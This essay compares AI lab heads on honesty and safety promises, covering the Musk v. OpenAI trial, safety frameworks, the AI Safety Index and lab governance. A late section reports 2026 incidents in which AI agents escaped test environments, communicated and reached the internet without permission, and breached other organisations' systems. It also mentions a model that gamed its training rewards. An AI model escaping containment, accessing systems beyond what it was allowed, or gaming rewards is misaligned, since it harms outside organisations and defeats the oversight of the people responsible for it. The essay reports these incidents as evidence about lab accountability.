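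The Standard reports that Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. When asked in recorded testimony whether she had thought Altman honest by autumn 2023, Murati paused for a long time and then answered, "Not always." Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her main concern, that Altman said one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person".

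Altman disagreed, testifying under oath, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He said there had been misunderstandings with the board, and Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*, quote him as saying that he "was not trying to deceive" it. He also doubted that candour was the full reason for his dismissal, since the board had asked him to come back the next morning. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Molo asked him if he always told the truth. Altman answered, as most honest people would have to, that he typically did but had told the occasional lie.

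When Musk complained in 2022 that a new Microsoft investment was a "bait and switch", Altman replied by text, "I agree this feels bad". Altman testified that he had only been trying to calm Musk down. The message is a mild example of what his critics describe, because he chose his words to suit the listener, though many people would answer an angry and powerful former partner the same way.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about his investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Trial documents showed that the investments were worth billions of dollars. Altman said he generally recused himself when there might be a conflict of interest.

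On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits (Sharon Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, *Fortune*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

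Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge as saying during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The verdict didn't depend on whom they believed, so it neither supports nor refutes the charge that Altman is dishonest.

### How much the testimony against Altman is worth

The main witnesses differ in what they had seen and what they stood to gain.

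| Person | View of Altman | Under oath? | Documents | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Showed a pattern of lying | Yes | 52-page memo, largely from Murati's material | Runs SSI, but still had a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 |
| Murati | Told people contradictory things | Yes | Screenshots and a 2022 feedback memo | Co-founded another AI company |
| Toner and McCauley | Could not rely on what he told the board | Yes | Received Sutskever's memo | Defending their own decision |
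| Amodei | Was the main problem at OpenAI | No | More than 200 pages of notes | Runs Anthropic |
| Musk | Betrayed OpenAI's founding promise | Yes | Emails and texts | Brought the lawsuit; runs xAI |
| Achiam | Was honest in direct dealings | Yes | None cited | Works for OpenAI |
| Taylor | Was forthright about conflicts of interest | Yes | A note in which Altman listed his conflicts | Chairs OpenAI's board; joined after the dismissal |

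Rivalry is a good reason to discount what Musk says and some reason to discount what Amodei says. It applies less to Murati and Sutskever. Murati criticised Altman's management in a private memo to him in September 2022, when she was still his chief technology officer. The memo was about "chaos and churn", not lying, but it shows that her complaints began before she had her own company. Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He risked harming a company he partly owned when he called Altman a liar.

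Testifying under oath makes deliberate lies riskier, but a sworn witness can still repeat hearsay. The philosopher Goldman made a similar point about experts who copy one another. Suppose each independent accuser doubles the odds that Altman is often dishonest. Eight would multiply the odds by $2^8$, or 256. But Sutskever got most of his screenshots from Murati, and the directors relied partly on Sutskever. If the eight had only three independent sources, the odds would still rise substantially, by a factor of $2^3$, or 8.

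Achiam's testimony deserves some weight, because a compulsive liar would probably have lied to him too. But it is only weak evidence against Murati's complaint. If Altman tells each person what they want to hear, many of them will think he is honest until they compare what he told them.

The evidence makes it likely that Altman repeatedly told colleagues inconsistent or misleading things. It is much weaker on whether he intended to deceive them, and on several of the episodes in Sutskever's memo.

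### Musk

Brockman and Sutskever were harsher about Musk in the email that questioned Altman's motives. They told him that the proposed company could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. He had also said he hated being chief executive, yet he insisted on the job so that everyone would know he was in charge.

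Musk had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he wanted about 25 per cent of the influence over a larger board. Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe he would give up control once AGI was close. They were predicting that he would break his word more than accusing him of lying, and we can't test the prediction because they rejected his terms.

At the trial, Sutskever said that Musk's push for a controlling stake had "felt aggressive". Altman testified that Musk had damaged morale by ranking researchers' accomplishments. He also recalled that when the founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while controlling it, Musk said that perhaps control should pass to his children. An OpenAI employee said Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman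 Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports testimony that Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

The most direct challenge to Musk's honesty concerns the lawsuit. OpenAI says he wanted a for-profit in 2017, and it published the registration of a company he had set up for that purpose. Musk replied that he had supported having a for-profit arm but objected to letting it overshadow the charity. In PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he describes gradually losing confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a non-profit.

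Almost everyone who testified against Musk had ties to OpenAI, so rivalry is as much of a problem here as in Altman's case. The choice of documents is also a problem. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk's lawyers of quoting Brockman's private notes selectively and prints more of the notes from the same day, but OpenAI also chose what to publish. The 2017 email is better evidence than the testimony because Brockman and Sutskever wrote it when they still wanted Musk as a partner.

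### Amodei

Sutskever's deposition also contains criticism of Amodei. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor refused. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were "not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This suggests that Amodei was ambitious and hard to work with, but not that he was dishonest.

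Farrow reports, citing someone who was in the room, that Altman once accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him. Altman named another executive as his source, but they called in the executive, who denied having said it. Altman then denied having made the claim. If the account is accurate, it reflects worse on Altman than on Amodei. In his notes on these disputes, Amodei blames Altman. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the Amodeis called Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

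Amodei also had something to gain from Altman's removal. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call on which Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Taking the call was not dishonest, but the proposed merger is another reason not to treat Amodei as a neutral judge of Altman.

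In Amodei's favour, Anthropic's seven founders had all been leaders at OpenAI, so six people who knew both him and Altman chose to work for Amodei. The founders also became very rich, so anyone who discounts the 2023 letter from OpenAI's employees because they had shares to protect should discount the founders' choice too. More recent criticism, such as Jacob Coxon's when he left Anthropic, has been mainly about the danger of what the company is building.

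### Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

The 2017 email mentions Hassabis too. Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". But they were his competitors, and gave no example of him being dishonest.

*Time* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, which they thought conflicted with its AI principles. Google said it was complying with those principles. The dispute is more about Google's commitments than about whether Hassabis tells colleagues the truth.

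Former employees have made more direct accusations against Zuckerberg's company. In October 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook hid what its own research showed about harm to users. She brought thousands of pages of internal documents. Zuckerberg replied that the idea that Facebook put profit above safety was "just not true". The company pointed out that Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives.

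Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had dealt with Zuckerberg in person, told senators in April 2025 that Meta had misled Congress about its dealings with China. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". These accusations concern social media, but they bear on whether the public can believe Meta about AI.

Some DeepMind employees complained that Suleyman bullied them, and in 2021 he apologised for having driven people too hard. This is relevant to how a lab head treats staff, but not to honesty.

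### Why the scrutiny is unequal

Musk's lawsuit put OpenAI's emails, private notes and personnel disputes into the public record and forced former colleagues to answer questions. No comparable case has made Anthropic's or DeepMind's files public. Some departing employees, such as Kokotajlo at OpenAI, have also had to choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise the company. The lack of similar stories about Amodei and Hassabis is therefore only weak evidence that they are more honest.

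A rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose that half of all lab heads seriously mislead their colleagues, and that honest ones never attract complaints. Suppose also that complaints about a dishonest head become public 20 per cent of the time without a lawsuit, and 90 per cent of the time with one. If there has been no lawsuit and no complaints have appeared, the probability that the head is honest is

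$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

This is barely higher than the 50 per cent we started with. If a lawsuit had opened the files and still produced no complaints, the figure would be 91 per cent.

However, litigation explains only part of the difference. Amodei's notes, Murati's feedback, Sutskever's memos and the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman all came before Musk sued. No other board in this comparison has publicly dismissed a lab head for a lack of candour. Altman probably has a worse record on honesty than Amodei or Hassabis, but a trial with access to Anthropic's or DeepMind's internal messages could narrow the gap.

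## Which safety promises were kept

Public promises are a fairer basis for comparing the lab heads than colleagues' testimony, because every large lab has made some and outsiders can check them against what the lab did. The most important promises are about safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

A lab can break a safety promise, or rewrite it before it is due. Rewriting is harder to judge because circumstances change. But a promise gives the public little protection if the lab drops it once keeping it looks burdensome.

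### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

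| Lab | Signed in Seoul? | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | May 2024 |
| Meta | Yes | February 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Mistral | Yes | No full framework by July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | No full framework by July 2026 |

The entries for Mistral and DeepSeek come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The index's graders were still asking both companies to publish a full framework.

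xAI's draft covered only future models, which it didn't name, and xAI said it would revise the draft within three months. The revision took about six. In the meantime xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, and published one six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The Index's graders found a deeper problem with xAI's framework, which is that nothing in it connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

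Mistral fits poorly with Amodei's view that scientists are more responsible. Its head, Mensch, is a researcher, and the company missed the Seoul deadline by well over a year. Mensch has said publicly that he doesn't believe in AGI, so he may think the frameworks are unnecessary, but Mistral still signed the Seoul commitments.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

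Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, but he had made the complaint before announcing the move.

A few days after the resignations, Fortune (2024) cited about six people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20 per cent. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent each year for four years or 5 per cent a year.

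That ambiguity makes a big difference, and so does the phrase "secured to date". Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023. Safety would get 20 units a year on the generous reading and 5 on the stingy one. If OpenAI's capacity then trebled, those amounts would be about 7 per cent and 1.7 per cent of the total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of *The New Yorker*'s investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI could have come close to keeping its promise on the stingy reading, but hardly anyone who heard "20 per cent" would have understood it that way.

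OpenAI offered a different defence in 2024, telling US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the team and the computing power in the same sentence. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it.

This also reflects on Altman more directly than most decisions, since allocating chips is one of a lab head's main jobs. It fits the case for researcher-led labs fairly well, because two researchers wanted resources for safety and a company with a business-first head turned them down. It doesn't show that Altman meant to mislead anyone when OpenAI made the pledge, even though colleagues have accused him of dishonesty in other matters.

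### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other lab had a safety framework. It set if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. Otherwise, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a company description quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

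Anthropic says it mostly followed its safety policy. Its page of policy updates lists several lapses from the policy's first year, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

But Anthropic also kept changing the rules:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse.
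- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that so few employees could do this that the overall risk hardly changed.

Each change has a reasonable explanation, though the last two made the policy easier to satisfy.

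The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and removed the commitment to pause. The current version from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

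Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead.
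- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation covers the most worrying case, in which several labs are close together and at least one is reckless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it doesn't promise to.

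### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time it finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, one lab probably couldn't provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

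Anthropic pointed out that it could have avoided the problem by defining the later safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It announced the change instead, which was better than quietly weakening the policy.

According to Semafor, an executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The same reasoning can lead a sincere lab head to keep racing. But everyone could foresee competition in 2023, and the commitment was valuable because it seemed to apply even when labs were competing. Almost any lab would agree to pause if it were sure it would lose nothing.

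The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Critics also recall Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy bound the company so that it could not give in to temptation later.

"Withdrew" seems more accurate than "broke" because Anthropic says it changed the rules before reaching the levels where the old ones would have been hardest to follow. But integrity depends partly on whether actions match words over time, and Anthropic did what its critics had feared. Amodei is accountable for the change because, under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose any policy changes to the board.

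The replacement promises are weaker but easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments.

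Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators is more important. By the end of November, three organisations (METR, SecureBio and Accenture) had "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic has kept the promise so far, though outsiders will learn more when the evaluators publish findings critical of the company.

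### OpenAI, Google and Meta on pausing

In April 2025 OpenAI also added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Index's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Two of these labs are researcher-led and two are business-first, so a research background did not prevent the retreat.

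Google's defence resembles Anthropic's. Semafor reports that Hassabis, like Amodei, had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. When it published the framework, Meta argued that labs should weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

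Google also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on its important new public models, including the results of safety tests. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without such a report, then published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use it. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The delay was short, but publishing results is the habit one would most expect a scientist to bring to running a lab.

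In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. The Index describes a similar change at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which banned military uses and later looked for defence work. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic in particular for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei has said he doesn't know what role, if any, Anthropic's model played in the strike.

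### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the most systematic attempt to compare the labs. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity)
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Staff collected public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

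The graders were David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Most are university researchers in computer science or AI governance, and Revanur runs an advocacy group. They graded against absolute standards, so in principle every company could have earned an A. The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's summary and range from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

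| Company | Head's background | Based in | Founded | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researcher | US | 2021 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Business | US | 2015 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Researcher | UK, US-owned | 2010 | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Business | US | 2004 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Not classified | China | 2019 | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not classified | China | 2009 | D- | D- | 0.87 |
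| xAI | Business | US | 2023 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Disputable | China | 2023 | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Researcher | France | 2023 | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic led in five of the six areas and OpenAI in risk assessment. The best grade for existential safety was a D+. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Both judgments can be right, because a C+ was enough for Anthropic to come first.

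The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. A C+ begins at 2.3, so a difference of 0.02 of a point accounts for OpenAI's apparent fall, and xAI would have avoided an F with another 0.05. Each grader also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven graders disagreed.

A bigger limitation is that the graders could judge only what they could see. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a lab that is careful but secretive will score badly in other areas too. Marking labs down for secrecy is defensible if the question is whom the public has reason to trust, but it means the Index doesn't directly measure how safe the models are.

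The institute isn't neutral about AI either. It called for a six-month pause in 2023, and Krueger, one of the graders, initiated the extinction statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. People who think the danger is overblown would presumably give Mistral a higher grade. The institute shows less sign of favouring particular companies, since Musk was an early funder and his lab got a failing grade.

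The reviewers thought the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial behavior and lobbying. Hassabis and Amodei are both researchers, but only Hassabis's company is on that list, so it doesn't divide researchers from business people.

### Whether researcher-led labs score better

We have looked at the careers of the heads of seven of the nine companies. Whether the researcher-led companies average higher than the others depends on how we classify DeepSeek. If it counts as business-first because Liang came from a hedge fund, the three researcher-led companies average 1.67 and the other four average 1.18. If it counts as researcher-led because Liang is an engineer who has co-written papers, the researcher-led companies average 1.37 and the rest average 1.42.

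Even a perfect result would have proved little. Three labs can occupy three of seven places in

$$\binom{7}{3} = \frac{7 \times 6 \times 5}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 35$$

ways. If background made no difference, the three researcher-led labs would still take the top three places once in 35 times, or about 3 per cent. That is just under the 5 per cent that researchers often use as a cut-off. If one researcher-led lab had slipped from third place to fourth, the chance of a result at least that good would be 2 in 35, or 5.7 per cent, and the finding would no longer pass.

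The three researcher-led labs came first, third and seventh, places that add up to 11. Of the 35 possible sets of three places, 15 add up to 11 or less. So if background were irrelevant, researcher-led labs would do at least this well about 43 per cent of the time.

Other explanations, such as a lab's age, fit the grades better. The three labs founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom three places, whereas the researcher-led labs did not take all the top places. Age could easily matter, because an older lab has had more time to hire a safety team and write down its rules. But anyone who tries enough explanations will find one that fits. If someone tries five unrelated explanations, each with a 1 in 35 chance of splitting the labs perfectly, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(34/35)^5$, or about 13 per cent.

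Scores also differ by country. All four labs that are not American-owned scored below 0.9, while four of the five American-owned labs scored above 1.3. Chinese companies work under different rules, and the Index's reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to China's regulations rather than the companies' own efforts. Comparing only the five American-owned labs reduces this problem and looks better for researchers, whose labs came first and third. If the five labs were ranked at random, the researchers' labs would place at least that well one time in five.

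The labs also have different customers. Large companies often want detailed documentation before they buy, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish the kind of material the graders reward. Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta have released models for anyone to download, which makes some safeguards impossible to enforce.

Finally, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and started a company to work on it. Anthropic's first place might reflect that aim more than its founders' research careers, and comparing seven labs can't separate the two.

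### How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the 2026 incidents

In spring and summer 2026, just after the Index's evidence ends, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Each lab then had to decide what to tell the public about its own failure, which was a harder test than those the Index covers. Most of the dates below come from the labs themselves.

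| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First signs noticed inside the lab | Late May | 23 July |
| Lab established what had happened | 20 July | 24 July |
| Affected organisations told | By 21 July | 27 July |
| Public told | 21 July | 30 July |
| Fuller account | 26 August | 31 August |
| Independent review | Published 26 August | Still planned on 31 August |

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it was faster to disclose it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company linked the break-in at Hugging Face to its agents one day before going public. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI had missed an earlier chance in late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure, when one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the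 internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that finding was.

Anthropic took longer to notice its incidents. The earliest dated from April, according to the news site The State of AI, and Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the public three days after that.

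OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic about disclosing. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and was investigating it, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. In Anthropic's case, two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of honesty, but only somewhat better, because once OpenAI had gone public, journalists and regulators were bound to ask other labs whether the same thing had happened to them.

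OpenAI did better than Anthropic on outside scrutiny. Its first statements gave little detail, and Fortune (2026) described significant pressure from security researchers and executives to say more. Five weeks after its first disclosure, OpenAI published a full technical report, and outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped check its findings. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. Anthropic was still only planning a METR review when it released *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after its own first disclosure. It did admit there that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

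Neither lab had disclosed everything by then. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be minor, but with so many under investigation, the public had probably heard about only a small part of the problem.

On this evidence, Altman's company and Amodei's behaved quite similarly. Each detected the problem late, disclosed it soon after understanding it, and admitted embarrassing mistakes.

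### Pausing without a promise

Both labs also slowed down in 2026, although they had weakened their commitments to do so. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident and delayed some training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July.

Anthropic says it had begun earlier. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it paused changes to its main training environments for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These are the company's own claims, but they are specific enough that employees could contradict them if they were false.

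On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. Johnson describes a delay to the model's release and limits on its use by employees. The two reports may be combining different decisions, since the passage Johnson quotes is about models Anthropic had already held back.

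In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, while conceding "many mistakes". He proposes that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. For Anthropic he announces a much easier promise, which is to try a wait of 14 days.

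Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. The delay may still hurt it if competitors use the time to catch up. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

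## The case that structure matters more than the person

Altman and Amodei had very different careers, yet both of their companies weakened their promises to pause and later paused anyway. Similarities like this suggest that comparing lab heads may be misguided. They all face largely the same competitors, and most of them need a lot of outside money. If those pressures mostly determine what a lab does, the public should worry less about the character of its head and more about who can scrutinize, overrule or dismiss that person.

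### The argument from incentives

A frontier lab needs tens of billions of dollars for chips, and investors provide the money because they expect growth. If the lab's head slows down for safety, customers and researchers move to competitors and the next round of funding gets harder to raise. The head must then speed up again or fall behind someone less cautious. After a few years, the labs still at the frontier will behave similarly, even if their heads began with different intentions.

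In *Sam Altman says trust me*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues for outside rules on AI labs. He was responding to a clip in which Altman explained why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. Marcus wrote that he had "zero confidence" that it would. He also wrote that OpenAI was short of cash and had released its GPT-6 Astra model even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He compared leaving safety to the labs with asking cigarette companies to make their own safety decisions. He favours federal regulation similar to what Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023, with an independent body that licenses the developers of advanced models.

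Altman gave a similar answer in June 2023, when a Bloomberg interviewer told him that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said. He added that people shouldn't trust any one person with this, that he neither had nor wanted shares with extra votes, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, but it could not make the decision last.

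Marcus's evidence is mostly about Altman and OpenAI. If Altman were the whole problem, a more honest chief executive would solve it. The argument from incentives is that a replacement would end up doing much the same, which is a stronger claim. The best evidence for it is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all retreated from commitments to pause.

Anthropic's plans for going public also fit the argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed for investors in October. By his account, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails, and it won't slow down on its own. Amodei had published his essay on pacing only six weeks earlier. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, so the warning about rivals may be exaggerated, but investors could reasonably expect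 Anthropic to act on it.

Investors may also pay less for shares in a cautious company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock for this reason. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 5 per cent discount would cost shareholders $100 billion.

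However, the labs do not all behave alike. Their scores in the AI Safety Index ran from 2.66 down to 0.33, though they are supposedly under the same pressure. The pressure also varies. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it could wait a few weeks more easily than a lab that is short of cash. Its commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power are a reason not to wait much longer. Investors didn't punish the delay it announced in November, and its shares rose. Incentives seem to limit what a lab head can do but not fully determine it.

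### Researchers who can leave

In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings article, a venture capitalist argued that people who care about the future of AI should pay less attention to chief executives and more to the researchers who build the models. One technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The best of them earned $5 million a year or more, and a lab that lost several at once could not quickly replace them.

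He also expects researchers to use this power better than their bosses would, because they hear more criticism, have less pride at stake when they change their minds, and have less reason to put the share price above everything else. AI researchers have already opposed military contracts and demanded protection for whistleblowers. He suggests they could go further and ask for a seat on the board or for a works council, which in some countries gives staff a formal right to advise executives.

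The article concedes that leaders still control budgets, that probably no single employee can stop a release, and that others will replace those who resign. For instance, Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew a lot of attention, but the company carried on.

Many researchers own shares in their labs, so they have a reason to care about the share price. OpenAI's staff used their power most effectively in November 2023, when they got their chief executive reinstated after the board fired him. The labs are also trying to automate research. If Anthropic's plan works, the company will depend less on any particular researcher each year, so researchers' threats to leave may have the least effect when the models are most dangerous.

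### Who can dismiss a lab head

Every frontier lab has a formal procedure for dismissing its head, but at Meta and xAI the head controls the votes.

| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Has anyone done so? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove | Yes, in 2023, under an earlier structure; Altman was back in four days |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose members a trust elects | No |
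| Google DeepMind | Google's management, and Alphabet's board above it | No |
| Meta | Formally the board, but Zuckerberg has most of the votes that elect it | No |
| xAI | Formally the board of SpaceX, which merged with xAI, but Musk has most of the votes | No |

**OpenAI.** In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled all of OpenAI. The company reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of a for-profit company. The foundation can remove that company's directors at any time, which is a strong power on paper. But nearly all of the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves.

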